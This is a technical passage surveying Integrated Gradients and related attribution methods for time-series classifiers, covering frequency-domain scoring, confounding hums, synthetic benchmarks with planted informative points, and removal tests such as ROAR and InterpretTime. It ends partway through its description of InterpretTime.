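A map over time steps shows when the evidence occurred, but some patterns run through the whole series. Mains electricity, for example, can add a 50 Hz hum to every reading of a vibration sensor. If engineers recorded all the faulty machines next to the same power cable, a model could learn to detect the hum instead of the fault. The hum would then be a confounder spread evenly across the series.

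Adding up the scores over a segment gives the total credit for a long pattern if the segment contains nothing else. It doesn't isolate a hum, because every reading also includes everything else the sensor picked up. Suppose the baseline is zero, and a reading of 3 consists of 1 from the hum and 2 from the machine's vibration. If the average slope there is 0.1, IG gives the time step a score of 0.3, and the map doesn't show that 0.1 of this came from the hum. At another step the hum may be −2 and the vibration +2, so the reading and its score are both zero. *Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) contrasts this with images, where an object in front hides the one behind it, so each pixel shows only one of them.

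Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, demonstrate the problem with recordings of spoken digits. They added pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, to the zeros only. The trained model classified 98 per cent of noisy recordings as zero, whatever the digit. To explain one recording, they used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer. The map over time differed visibly from that of a model trained on clean data only in giving credit to the silence before and after the word. Recordings of a machine that runs continuously would lack even this clue, because they contain no silence. When they scored frequencies instead, the credit was concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

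The same problem affects attempts to correct the model. If a person used the method of Kraus and colleagues to penalise reliance on a hum, they would have to mark every time step as irrelevant, which would penalise the model for relying on any part of the series.

### Scoring waves instead of readings

The Fourier transform rewrites a series as a sum of waves. Each wave completes a whole number of cycles, k, over the length of the series. The transform stores two numbers for each wave, the sizes of its cosine and sine parts. The wave k = 0 is a flat line at the series' mean. Adding the waves gives back the original series exactly.

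Vielhaben and colleagues use this to score frequencies without retraining the model. They place the inverse transform in front of the network's first layer as a "virtual inspection layer". The combined model takes the waves as input, rebuilds the series from them and passes it to the original network, so its predictions are unchanged. Any attribution method can then score the waves. Vielhaben and colleagues developed the idea for LRP but also tried it with IG.

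With IG and a zero baseline, the score of wave k is

IG(k) = Σₜ xₖ(t) × (average slope at time step t)

where xₖ(t) is the part of the reading at t that comes from wave k. One can picture a grid with a row for each wave and a column for each time step, in which each cell holds that wave's part of the reading times the average slope. Adding up a column gives the ordinary IG score of a time step, and adding up a row gives the score of a frequency. Both maps therefore have the same total. The slopes are the same in both because scaling every wave by α scales the whole series by α, so the path doesn't change. A single IG run is enough for both maps if the software keeps the average slopes. If it keeps only the finished scores, the user has to divide each one by its reading, which fails where the reading is zero. Vielhaben and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator to avoid this.

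Cross-domain IG, which Kechris and colleagues introduced, covers any transform Φ that is invertible and differentiable. Writing z = Φ(x) for the transformed series and z′ = Φ(x′) for the transformed baseline, the definition for real-valued transforms is

IG(i) = (zᵢ − z′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(Φ⁻¹(z′ + α(z − z′))) / ∂zᵢ dα

The Fourier transform produces complex numbers, for which the original IG formula isn't defined. Kechris and colleagues write each one as zₖ = pₖ + i·qₖ, treat pₖ and qₖ as two separate real inputs, and add their scores:

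IG(k) = (pₖ − p′ₖ) × (average slope for pₖ) + (qₖ − q′ₖ) × (average slope for qₖ)

Completeness carries over, since this is ordinary IG on a list of real inputs that is twice as long.

Kechris and colleagues show that their method, when used with the Fourier transform, is equivalent to IG with a virtual inspection layer. Their formula for this case contains a factor of 2, which is correct for a wave that the software lists once. Standard Fourier routines list most waves twice, as k and T − k, so applying the factor to every entry and adding them up would double the total. The completeness check would reveal this mistake.

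The two approaches can give different answers from rescaled time-step IG when the transform is nonlinear, for example when it takes the logarithm of the frequencies' strengths. A straight path between the transformed series then corresponds to a curved path between the original ones, and the model's slopes along that curve can differ from those along the straight path that time-step IG uses.

Completeness holds for every such transform, so it can't be used to choose between them. Scoring by frequency also has the opposite weakness to scoring by time step, since it can hide a model's reliance on a single moment. Suppose a series is zero except for a spike of 1 at one step, and the model outputs the reading at that step. A map over time gives the spike the full score of 1. The spike consists of waves of every frequency in equal amounts, so each of the T entries in the frequency map gets 1/T.

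### The transform of a finished map

Kraus and colleagues say they apply the idea of Vielhaben and colleagues to IG, but their calculation is different. They first compute a score for each time step and then take the Fourier transform of those scores. This gives the frequencies at which the scores rise and fall, which may differ from the frequencies the model uses.

Let the series be a single cosine, x(t) = cos(2πkt/T), and let the model be a linear detector of that cosine:

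F = (2/T) × Σₜ x(t) · cos(2πkt/T)

The output is 1 for this series and 0 for a baseline of zeros. The slope at each time step is (2/T)·cos(2πkt/T), so the IG score is (2/T)·cos²(2πkt/T). Leaving out the constant 2/T, the map is

cos²(2πkt/T) = ½ + ½·cos(2π·2k·t/T)

The transform of the cos² map has peaks at 0 and 2k but none at k. For a 50 Hz hum, the peaks would be at 0 and 100 Hz. In the absolute-value version that Kraus and colleagues use, the map is |cos|·cos, and its main peak is at k. The table gives the peak heights for both transformed maps and the share of the output for the frequency scores.

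| Method | 0 | k | 2k | 3k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transform of the plain IG map | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Transform of the absolute-value map | 0 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Virtual inspection layer with IG, or Cross-domain IG | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The result in the last row is unsurprising because the series contains only frequency k. Every other frequency equals its baseline of zero, so completeness forces all the credit onto k. For a fairer example, suppose the series contains a 50 Hz hum and an 8 Hz vibration of the same height, and the model detects only the hum. Cross-domain IG gives 1 to the hum and 0 to the vibration. The transform of the plain IG map has peaks at 0, 42, 58 and 100 Hz, but none at 8 or 50 Hz. These peaks appear because an IG score is a reading multiplied by a slope, and multiplying two waves produces waves at the sum and difference of their frequencies.

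Taking absolute values helps because |x(t)| is positive on average, so multiplying by it preserves the frequencies of the slopes. However, it can also highlight a frequency that the series doesn't contain. If the series has only the 8 Hz vibration and the model detects only 50 Hz, the output is zero and Cross-domain IG gives every frequency zero. But the transform of the absolute-value map has its largest peak at 50 Hz, with a height of 0.64.

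That is misleading when explaining one prediction, but it can be useful in training. A penalty at 50 Hz would make the model less sensitive to the hum, even on series that don't contain it. With plain IG, the same penalty would be zero in the single-cosine example. The absolute value therefore matters for a penalty on frequencies, but not for one on time steps.

### Baselines for frequencies

Frequency scores also depend on the baseline, most visibly at k = 0, the mean of the recording. Vielhaben and colleagues applied LRP to a network that sorts heartbeats into five categories with 95.3 per cent accuracy. In the time domain, the map of a normal beat highlighted the sharp central spike that cardiologists also examine. In the frequency domain, k = 0 scored highest in 44.3 per cent of the test beats. They conclude that for these beats the model relies on the mean instead of the features that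 cardiologists use.

The conclusion is plausible but uncertain. LRP, like IG with a zero baseline, scores the flat wave in proportion to the mean. If the recordings all sit well above zero, the mean can get a high score even if it is the same in every category and so can't help tell them apart. Shifting the recordings up or down and checking whether the predictions change would test this more directly.

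Cross-domain IG also allows other baselines, such as the same series with one component filtered out. If the baseline is the recording without its 50 Hz hum, only the hum changes along the path. Every other component scores zero, and by completeness the hum's score is the model's output on the recording minus its output on the filtered recording. Computing this difference takes two model calls and no gradients. The series on the path are also more realistic, because the machine's own vibration stays at full strength while the hum fades, much as it would if someone moved the sensor away from the cable.

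The same baseline is useful for time-step IG. The baseline and the input then differ at each time step only by the hum's part of the reading, so the map shows when the hum affected the output. Both uses require the user to suspect 50 Hz in advance. They also miss redundant evidence, because the hum scores zero if signs of the fault alone would have brought the output to its maximum. Kechris and colleagues used only zero baselines in their tests and leave a thorough comparison of baselines to future work.

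### Tests with known frequencies

In 2023, *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series Data* tested IG and three other attribution methods on simulated series. Some of the patterns in these series were in properties such as frequency, not in particular time steps. The paper identified IG and DeepLIFT as candidates for a redesign that could reveal such properties. Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi reached a similar conclusion in *What about the Latent Space?*, which added more types of classifier and a predictive-maintenance dataset with known patterns. The virtual inspection layer is one such redesign, and Vielhaben and colleagues measured its accuracy.

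They generated series of 2,560 steps from sine waves and trained a small network to report which of four frequencies (5, 16, 32 and 53 cycles per series) were present. The network was right more than 99 per cent of the time, so they assumed that it used those frequencies. They then measured the share of all positive credit that went to whichever of the four were present. With almost no noise in the series, this share was 0.94 for IG and 0.51 for the plain gradient. With a lot of noise, it was 0.80 and 0.46. Much of the rest of IG's positive credit in the noisy series went to frequencies above 60, where there was only noise.

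This is good evidence that IG can find the right frequencies, but only in an easy case. The network had just two hidden layers and behaved almost linearly, and IG, LRP and the gradient multiplied by the input all gave the same results. IG has more opportunity to go wrong in deeper networks.

Vielhaben and colleagues also divided each series into windows and scored the frequencies within each one, which is useful for a hum that comes and goes. But short windows can't separate neighbouring frequencies. In the nearly noise-free series, the share of credit on the right frequencies fell from 0.94 for the whole series to 0.80 with windows half as long, 0.67 with windows a quarter as long and 0.36 with windows a tenth as long.

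A harder test suggests that methods designed for this purpose can do better. Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*, trained a network to recognise the twelve tones of a telephone keypad. Each tone was a pair of frequencies in one short window, and the series also contained up to four irrelevant frequencies that could be just as strong. LRP with a virtual inspection layer reached an average precision of 0.86, where 1 means the two true frequencies always rank first. Two methods that hide parts of the frequency content and measure how the prediction changes both reached 0.97. The comparison didn't include IG, so its score on such a task is unknown.

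### The Cross-domain IG experiments

Kechris and colleagues begin with a hand-built network that separates cosines of about 1 Hz from cosines of about 4 Hz. One of its filters passes waves below 2.5 Hz, and the other passes waves above. The frequency map put all the credit on the cosine's own frequency, while the map over time showed a periodic pattern that was hard to interpret. They also prove that, for one filter, the score equals the wave's height times the filter's gain at that frequency, divided by π. As in the single-cosine example, the series contains only one frequency, which must receive all the credit, so only the size of the score is informative here.

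The other three examples use existing models. The first estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor that measures blood flow with light. In one window, where the estimate was off by 0.93 beats per minute, the credit fell on the true heart rate and on twice that frequency. In another, where the estimate was off by 26.78 beats per minute, the credit fell on frequencies unrelated to the heart. These two windows show how a user might spot an unreliable estimate, but they don't show how often this check would work.

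Kechris and colleagues then ran a removal test on data from 15 people. They either removed the highest-scoring frequencies or time steps or kept only those, and recorded how many beats per minute the estimate moved. For comparison, they did the same with random frequencies.

| Change to the series | Frequencies ranked by IG | Time steps ranked by IG | Random frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 3.125% | 66.4 | 10.1 | 8.5 |
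| Remove 25% | 133.6 | 50.9 | 37.0 |
| Keep only 3.125% | 38.0 | 94.6 | 123.7 |
| Keep only 25% | 20.1 | 57.3 | 100.4 |

The frequency ranking clearly beats chance. Its advantage over the time-step ranking is harder to interpret, because a pulse occupies a handful of frequencies but nearly every time step. Removing 3 per cent of the frequencies can erase the pulse, while removing 3 per cent of the time steps leaves most of it in place. The result supports describing this model by frequency, but it is weaker evidence that IG ranks the frequencies correctly. A stricter test would compare IG's ranking with one based on each frequency's strength in the series, a control that Frehr and colleagues include in their tests, instead of with random choice.

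The second model detects epileptic seizures in recordings of brain activity from 19 electrodes. The transform was independent component analysis, which separates the mixed channels into statistically independent sources. In the recording shown, the source containing most of the seizure activity got the highest score, and sources containing muscle activity got almost none. Across subjects, removing the top source changed the seizure probability by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.01 for removing a random source. Keeping only the top source changed it by 0.07, compared with 0.44 for keeping only a random source. These results also show that the ranking is better than chance, but not that the map is accurate below the top source.

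The third example is TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model, applied to an artificial series made of a trend and a seasonal cycle. For the next time step, IG attributed 7.5 units of the forecast to the trend and −1.96 to the season, close to the true values. Further ahead, where the error had grown from 0.2 to 2.14, the trend's share was off by 21 per cent and the season's by 5.1 per cent. Kechris and colleagues conclude that the model underestimates the trend. The true values describe how the series continues, not how TimesFM computes its forecast, so this example illustrates the attributions but does not test them.

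Kechris and colleagues also compare methods on the spoken-digit recordings, using a faithfulness score where lower is better. When they scored frequencies for the digit task, Cross-domain IG got 0.19 and IG with a virtual inspection layer got 0.252. On the task of identifying the speaker's sex, Cross-domain IG got 0.446 and the virtual inspection layer got 0.428. They prove that the two methods are equivalent for this transform, so these gaps can't come from the methods. Differences in set-up are a more likely cause, since they took the virtual inspection layer's figures from an earlier paper. Differences of similar size between other methods in the comparison deserve the same caution.

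Frehr and colleagues found another reason to be wary of such scores. On sleep recordings, they added back the frequencies that a rival method ranked highest and measured the model's probability for the correct class. The probability quickly reached 0.95 on average, although the model classifies only 80 per cent of complete recordings correctly.

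## Tests on synthetic series with known informative points

On a real series, nobody knows which time steps a network relies on, so there is nothing to check an IG map against. As in the tests with known frequencies, researchers therefore generate the data. They create series in which only certain readings differ between the classes, train a network on them, and check whether the highest scores fall on those readings.

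### Scoring a map against a known answer

Precision is the share of the highlighted readings that are informative. Recall is the share of the informative readings that the map highlights. Both depend on the cut-off for highlighting, so researchers usually compute them at many cut-offs and take the area under each curve, called the AUP for precision and the AUR for recall. A third measure, the AUPRC, is the area under a plot of precision against recall. In its standard form, it depends only on how the map ranks the readings.

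AUR can also depend on how evenly the scores are spread. Suppose three informative readings score 1, 0.4 and 0.1, and every other reading scores zero. The ranking is perfect, but if the cut-off rises from 0 to 1, recall falls to two thirds at 0.1 and to one third at 0.4. The AUR is then 0.5, the mean of the three scores. A method that gave all three readings a score of 1 would have an AUR of 1 without ranking them any better. IG scores vary with the size of each reading, so this way of computing AUR favours methods that push every score towards 0 or 1.

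### The 70-dataset benchmark

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) made the first systematic comparison of this kind in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. Each of their series has 50 time steps and 50 channels, or 2,500 readings. The background comes from one of seven random processes, such as plain noise or noisy sine waves. In most layouts, they add 1 to the informative readings in one class and subtract 1 from those in the other.

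Ten layouts of informative readings, each combined with seven backgrounds, make 70 datasets. In some layouts, the informative readings form a box in the middle of the series, and in others the box's position varies. Informative readings make up more than 35 per cent of all readings when the box is normal-sized and less than 10 per cent when it is small. Other layouts use a few time steps across most channels, or a few channels across most time steps. In two layouts, only the position of the informative readings distinguishes the classes.

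Ismail and colleagues tested an LSTM (which reads the series one step at a time), an LSTM variant that can look back at earlier inputs, a temporal convolutional network (TCN) and a transformer. They report results only for networks with more than 95 per cent accuracy. They compared ten attribution methods, including IG, with a random ranking.

Besides precision and recall, they measured how accuracy fell as they masked the highest-scoring readings, first enough to account for 10 per cent of the total score, then 20 per cent, and so on. They replaced the masked readings with new values from the original background process, because zeros could produce series unlike the training data.

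In *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021) argue that tests that replace the top-ranked inputs and measure the model's accuracy may be unreliable unless the researcher knows what uninformative data look like. On images of handwritten digits, they got one accuracy curve when they replaced the top pixels with the true black background, another when they used the average pixel value, and a third when they retrained the network after the replacement.

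The precision and recall in the 2020 study are weighted by score:

Precision = (score on highlighted informative readings) / (score on all highlighted readings)

Recall = (score on highlighted informative readings) / (score on all informative readings)

For example, suppose four informative readings score 5, 2, 1 and 0, and two uninformative readings score 1 each. Highlighting the top 70 per cent of the total score picks out the 5 and the 2. Precision is 1 and recall is 7/8, although only half of the informative readings are highlighted. The informative reading that scores zero doesn't reduce recall, so this measure can't detect when IG misses an informative reading because it equals the baseline.

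Ismail and colleagues' main finding was that the methods located informative time steps better than informative channels within those steps. They counted a time step as informative if any of its channels was, and a channel as informative if it was informative at any time step. The area under the precision-recall curve was higher for time steps than for channels. When a time step was informative, the maps tended to highlight nearly all of its channels, including those that contained only noise, so recall for channels was very high but precision was very low. The layouts vary time and channels in the same way, with few informative time steps in some and few informative channels in others, so the gap probably isn't a side effect of the design.

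A test with handwritten digits supports this. Ismail and colleagues fed the same images to a TCN as one channel of 784 steps, two channels of 392 steps, or 28 channels of 28 steps. The saliency maps were clear for the single channel and harder to read for the other two layouts. The researchers say the mathematical reason is an open question.

This result is fairly encouraging for someone who only wants to know *when* the evidence occurred, but it concerns attribution methods in general, not IG specifically. The choice of network affected precision and recall the most, and the study found no clear differences between attribution methods. On LSTMs, masking the top-scoring readings lowered accuracy much as masking readings in random order did.

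### Temporal saliency rescaling

Ismail and colleagues used the better performance on time steps to improve the channel scores. Their method, temporal saliency rescaling (TSR), works on top of any attribution method:

1. Compute the ordinary attribution map.
2. Set all the channels at one time step to zero, compute a new map, and add up the absolute changes in all the scores. This is the relevance of that time step. Repeat for every step.
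3. At each time step whose relevance exceeds a threshold, set one channel at a time to zero and add up the changes in the same way. This is the relevance of the channel.
4. Multiply the two relevances to get the final score. Time steps below the threshold score zero.

A channel can no longer score highly just because it shares a time step with an informative channel.

When used with IG, TSR has some of IG's problems but not others. In the four-step example, where the IG scores are 1, 1, 0 and 2, the relevances of the time steps are 2, 2, 0 and 2. Step 3 still scores zero because setting a zero reading to zero changes nothing. In the redundant pattern of ten steps, where the output is the sum of the readings capped at 1, each step has a relevance of 0.2. Removing a step doesn't change the output, but its IG score is redistributed among the other nine steps, so TSR still gives redundant steps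 a nonzero relevance. Because TSR adds up absolute changes, its relevances don't keep the sign of the IG scores or satisfy completeness.

The published figures for TSR use the plain gradient, not IG. The table gives results for a TCN, for which Deep SHAP is the best of the standard methods compared.

| Method | AUPR, middle box | AUP | AUR | AUPR, moving box | AUP | AUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
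| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.328 | 0.457 | 0.225 | 0.229 | 0.394 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.344 | 0.344 | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.435 |
| TSR with gradient | 0.399 | 0.381 | 0.471 | 0.335 | 0.326 | 0.456 |

TSR improved every measure, but the scores remain low. In a normal-sized box dataset, random highlighting would have a precision of roughly 0.35 or more, because that share of the readings is informative. For IG, the evidence is a set of example maps, which Ismail and colleagues found clearer after rescaling. They found the same for most other methods, but not for SmoothGrad or Gradient SHAP, which both add noise to the input.

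TSR also takes a lot of computation. Scoring every channel at every step of a 50-by-50 series requires 2,550 new maps. If the threshold keeps only a tenth of the time steps, it requires 300. With 50 path points per IG map, that is 15,000 gradient evaluations, compared with 50 for a single map. A faster variant masks each time step once and each channel once, which requires 100 maps.

*WinTSR* (Islam and Fox, 2025), a windowed successor to TSR, reduces computation by measuring changes in the prediction instead of changes in a map. It replaces all the channels at a time step with random values and records how far the prediction moves, does the same for each single reading, and multiplies the two changes. It ran 32 to 367 times faster than TSR with IG. But it loses TSR's advantage on redundant patterns, because removing one of ten interchangeable steps leaves the prediction unchanged, so that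 step scores zero. Islam and Fox tested WinTSR only on real data, where it had the best average rank in removal tests, so how well it finds planted points is unknown.

### Training a network to have cleaner maps

Since the network affects the maps more than the method does, another option is to change the network. Saliency-guided training, which Ismail and colleagues proposed in 2021, does this while the network is learning. For each training series, the program finds the k readings with the smallest gradients and replaces them with random values from the same range. It then minimises

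Loss = classification error + λ × (difference between the outputs on the original and masked series)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of class probabilities. It trains the network to ignore readings it hardly used. Ismail and colleagues report higher precision and recall on multivariate time series, and clearer maps from several gradient-based methods.

The procedure doubles the memory needed, and on a standard image dataset each pass through the data took 75 seconds instead of 24. It also produces a different network, so it can't help explain one already in use. It doesn't discourage reliance on a confounder either. If the network already has steep gradients on a confounding pattern, the procedure will mask other readings and leave that pattern in place.

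### Switch-Feature and State

More recent papers often use two smaller synthetic datasets, Switch-Feature and State. In Switch-Feature, each series has three channels and 100 time steps. A hidden state, which lasts about 20 steps on average, determines which one channel is active. The label at each step is a random draw whose probability depends on the active channel's reading. The informative points are therefore the active channel's readings, which make up 100 of the 300 readings in each series.

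Jang and colleagues tested IG on a recurrent network trained on this dataset. ContraLSP and Extrmask, the strongest competing methods on these measures, train a mask for the series instead of computing gradients along a path.

| Method | AUP | AUR |
|---|---|---|
| ContraLSP | 0.970 | 0.851 |
| Extrmask | 0.978 | 0.745 |
| TIMING | 0.926 | 0.434 |
| IG | 0.918 | 0.433 |
| Dynamask | 0.362 | 0.754 |

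IG's precision is close to the best, and far above the one third that random highlighting would achieve. Its recall (AUR) is about half of ContraLSP's, but some of this gap may come from how AUR treats graded scores, so the gap doesn't show that IG missed half of the informative readings. TIMING, the version of IG that keeps some segments fixed, barely changes either figure. On Cumulative Prediction Difference, which removes the top-ranked readings in turn and adds up the changes in the prediction, IG beats both ContraLSP and Extrmask.

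Every time step in Switch-Feature contains exactly one informative reading, so the dataset tests only whether IG picks the right channel, not whether it finds the right time steps. Ismail and colleagues found choosing the channel to be the harder task.

The points marked as informative may also differ from those the network relies on. The second channel's reading averages −1.0 when that channel is active, and −0.5 and −0.2 when the other channels are active. A network could therefore infer much of the hidden state from the second channel alone, particularly if it averages over neighbouring steps. A faithful map of that network would highlight the second channel throughout, but scoring it against the known answer would count most of those highlights as errors. High accuracy can't rule this out, because the labels are random draws and even an ideal predictor would get only about 70 per cent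 of them right.

The State dataset has a similar design, with 200 steps and two hidden states, and the first of its three channels is never informative. According to Jang and colleagues, the second state, in which the third channel is informative, occurs about 90 per cent of the time. A map that highlighted the third channel at every step would therefore have a precision and recall of about 0.9, even though it never varied over time.

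A method that does well on Switch-Feature can do poorly on State. Extrmask's AUP fell from 0.978 on Switch-Feature to 0.557 on State, and its AUR from 0.745 to 0.012. DeepLIFT, whose scores on Switch-Feature were within 0.001 of IG's, had an AUP of 0.926 and an AUR of 0.359 on State.

### Patterns hidden in a single channel

The datasets in *SHAPEX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) are a better test of locating time steps. Each series has only one channel, so a method can succeed only by finding the right steps among 800. Huang and colleagues insert short patterns, called motifs, into a background wave and train networks on 10,000 such series. The class depends on the number of motifs in the MCC datasets and on their type in the MTC datasets. The motifs are much taller than the background in the versions marked H and the same height as the background in those marked E.

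Huang and colleagues added the E versions because earlier synthetic data often used very tall patterns, so a method could do well just by highlighting extreme values. In real recordings, the informative pattern may be no taller than its surroundings, as with some of the smaller waves in a heartbeat.

The table gives the AUPRC of each method on an LSTM.

| Method | MCC-E | MCC-H | MTC-E | MTC-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
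| ShapeX | 0.742 | 0.817 | 0.603 | 0.670 |
| IG | 0.475 | 0.514 | 0.247 | 0.445 |
| Dynamask | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.124 | 0.234 |
| TimeX++ | 0.377 | 0.480 | 0.131 | 0.317 |
| TimeX | 0.241 | 0.501 | 0.201 | 0.187 |
| WinIT | 0.204 | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.156 |

IG came second on all four datasets, ahead of several methods designed for time series. Its score on MTC-E was still poor, though taller motifs raised it from 0.247 to 0.445. Taller motifs would be expected to help because IG multiplies each slope by the reading's distance from the baseline.

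IG's scores also varied with the network:

| Network | MCC-E | MCC-H | MTC-E | MTC-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.475 | 0.514 | 0.247 | 0.445 |
| Transformer | 0.363 | 0.436 | 0.147 | 0.310 |
| Convolutional network | 0.339 | 0.410 | 0.343 | 0.353 |

The LSTM gave the best result on three of the four datasets, although LSTMs were the hardest networks to interpret in the 2020 benchmark. That benchmark's series had 50 channels, which may have caused the difficulty, while these have only one. With the transformer, IG dropped out of second place on the MCC datasets because TimeX and TimeX++ both beat it.

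Huang and colleagues' method, ShapeX, first learns typical patterns from the labelled training data. It then divides a series into segments that match those patterns and gives each segment a Shapley value. To remove a segment for this calculation, it replaces the segment's readings with a straight line between its ends.

ShapeX learns which patterns distinguish the classes before it analyzes the network, so it can find the planted motifs even if the network relies on only part of them. This advantage complicates the comparison. On MCC-H, its AUPRC was between 0.81 and 0.83 for all four types of model that Huang and colleagues tested. They take this stability as a sign of robust explanations, but a faithful method should give different maps for networks that rely on different parts of the series. IG's lower scores may partly reflect real differences between the networks.

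### Whether the network uses the planted points

All these tests assume that the network relies on the readings the designer made informative. Jang and colleagues object that nothing guarantees this, and Ismail and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that a model might not need all the informative readings.

In the middle-box layout with plain noise, the network can classify a series from very few informative readings. Each informative reading averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, so the sum of three has the correct sign about 96 per cent of the time. A network could therefore pass the 95 per cent accuracy threshold by using three of at least 875 informative readings. A faithful map would highlight those three and could miss 99 per cent of the readings marked as informative.

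The network may also respond to uninformative readings. Training rarely reduces every unnecessary weight to zero, so noise in an irrelevant channel can shift the output for a particular series without changing the predicted class. IG would correctly attribute part of the output to that noise, but the benchmark would count this as an error. This might explain some of the low precision within time steps, and it would fit with the scores depending more on the network than on the attribution method.

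Masking partly answers the objection because it tests the network itself. If the background is independent noise, replacing uninformative readings with new noise leaves the data statistically unchanged, so average accuracy shouldn't fall. If replacing the readings highlighted by the map does lower average accuracy, the network must rely on at least some of them.

If accuracy stays high, the result is ambiguous. Suppose a network adds up all 875 informative readings in the middle box. Its accuracy would fall to 95 per cent only after about 94 per cent of them had been replaced. Until then, even a perfect map would produce a flat curve, much like a random ranking. The flat curves for LSTMs could therefore mean either that the maps were wrong or that the networks relied on many readings at once.

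The masking results also conflicted with the known answers, because in most cases the methods with the steepest fall in accuracy had the lowest precision and recall. Ismail and colleagues conclude that a steep fall doesn't prove that a method correctly identified what the network uses. A method with low recall could still be correct if the network needs only a few readings, but neither test can show whether it does.

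*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) presents a software package for building such tests. The user chooses a background, such as noise or a random walk, and adds a pattern in a window whose position can vary between series. The package records the window as the known answer and offers eight measures of how well an attribution map matches it. One measure is the share of the total score inside the window, and another checks whether the highest score falls there. The package makes future comparisons easier to reproduce, but Baer reports no results for IG or any other attribution method.

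These tests usually assume that the network relies on the planted pattern. Baer argues that this is probably true if the network is accurate and the pattern is the only difference between the classes. However, the generating process may accidentally create another difference, which the network then learns as a shortcut.

The example dataset in Baer's paper shows how easily this could happen. One class contains a single upward pulse, and the other contains an oscillation that averages about zero. The program then standardises the series. If it standardises each one separately, subtracting the mean pushes the background below zero in the series with a pulse but leaves it near zero in the oscillating series. A network could then tell the classes apart from readings outside the window, which are labelled uninformative. One check is to train a second network on the background readings alone. If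 it predicts the class better than chance, those readings also carry information about the class.

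## Tests that remove time steps from real series

Removal tests check an attribution map against the model's behaviour, so they work on real recordings, which have no planted pattern. If the model relies on the time steps with the highest scores, replacing the readings at those steps should change its prediction a lot, and replacing the readings at the lowest-scoring steps should change it very little. The tests need replacement values because a network built for 48 hourly readings can't accept 47.

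### Accuracy and predictions

Some removal tests measure how much the model's accuracy falls, and others measure how much its predictions change. Accuracy depends on the labels as well as the model. For example, in a hospital where every patient wears the extra sensor, the model that predicts death from the sensor's spike in the heart-rate trace predicts death for nearly everyone. A correct map gives the spike a high score, but deleting the spike corrects most of the predictions, so accuracy rises and the map does badly on an accuracy test. Jang and colleagues object to accuracy tests for this reason. The change in the predictions doesn't depend on the labels, and here it would be large, which would correctly support the map.

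One common way to measure that change is to count how often the predicted class stays the same, but this misses a fall in its probability from 0.95 to 0.55. Another is to record the change in probability itself.

Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (*Time to Focus*, 2022) measured both accuracy and agreement with the original predictions, using a convolutional network and 100 test series from each of six datasets. They started with a series of zeros and restored the readings in order of their scores. The table gives the percentage of readings they had to restore before the network made its original prediction for 90 per cent of the series. Feature ablation changes readings directly and records the effect on the output.

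| Dataset | IG | Shapley value sampling | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ECG5000 | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| CharacterTrajectories | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| UWaveGestureLibraryAll | 12 | 9 | 26 |
| FaceDetection | 63 | 68 | 25 |
| FordA | 70 | 65 | 44 |

IG needed few of the readings on four datasets and most of them on the other two. The low figures are hard to interpret without a random ranking for comparison. On Anomaly, all twelve methods reached 90 per cent agreement with 1 per cent of the readings, so that result is not evidence for any of them.

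*Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* (2026) explains a heartbeat classifier with IG and Grad-CAM, which highlights broader regions. Removing the top-ranked 20 per cent of the recording reduced the model's confidence by 42.6 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for a random selection used as a control.

Random selection is a weak control for IG because IG's top-ranked readings tend to be large. In a heart recording, these are often in the sharp central spike, while randomly selected readings are mostly in flatter stretches. Ranking the readings by size alone would be a stricter control, because it would show whether the gradients add any information beyond size.

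### Retraining after removal

Removing readings can change a prediction because the series has lost information or because the altered series is out-of-distribution. Remove and retrain (ROAR) is one way to separate these effects. The researcher removes the top-ranked readings from both the training and test data, trains a new model, and measures how much worse it performs. Because the new model was trained on series with gaps, the gaps in the test data are familiar to it.

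*Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* applies ROAR to hospital records. It plots performance against the share of features removed and takes the area under the curve, so a lower area means that performance fell faster. IG beat a random ranking on all four networks tested, although the margin varied:

| Network | IG | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| TCN | 0.593 | 0.605 |
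| LSTM | 0.586 | 0.615 |
| Transformer | 0.588 | 0.662 |
| IMV-LSTM | 0.465 | 0.669 |

On the LSTM, the plain gradient did better than IG, with an area of 0.558.

ROAR tests a different model from the one the map explains. Suppose the original model relies entirely on the sensor spike, but the patients' symptoms predict death equally well. Once the spike is removed, the retrained model learns the symptoms and performs just as well. The spike would then look unimportant, even though the original model used nothing else. ROAR is therefore a poor way to check a map for confounders, because it measures whether the data contain a substitute for the removed readings.

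### InterpretTime

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, make the same objection to ROAR. Their alternative, InterpretTime, trains the network on partly corrupted series from the start, so the researcher can test that network without retraining it:

1. During training, replace blocks of one to seven time steps with random values. The share replaced varies from batch to batch, between 0 and 80 per cent. The random values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, like the standardised data.
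2. Compute the attribution map of a test series and keep only the positive scores, which mark readings that support the prediction.
3. Replace the top 5 per cent of these readings with random values, then the top 15 per cent, and so on until none are left.
4. At each stage, compute the fall in the predicted class's probability as a share of its original value. A fall from 0.8 to 0.2 gives 0.75.
5. Plot this drop against the share of the whole series replaced, and take the area under the curve.

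A higher area means that the map ranked influential readings near the top. InterpretTime also removes readings from the bottom of the ranking upwards, which should have little effect, and combines the two areas into a second score:

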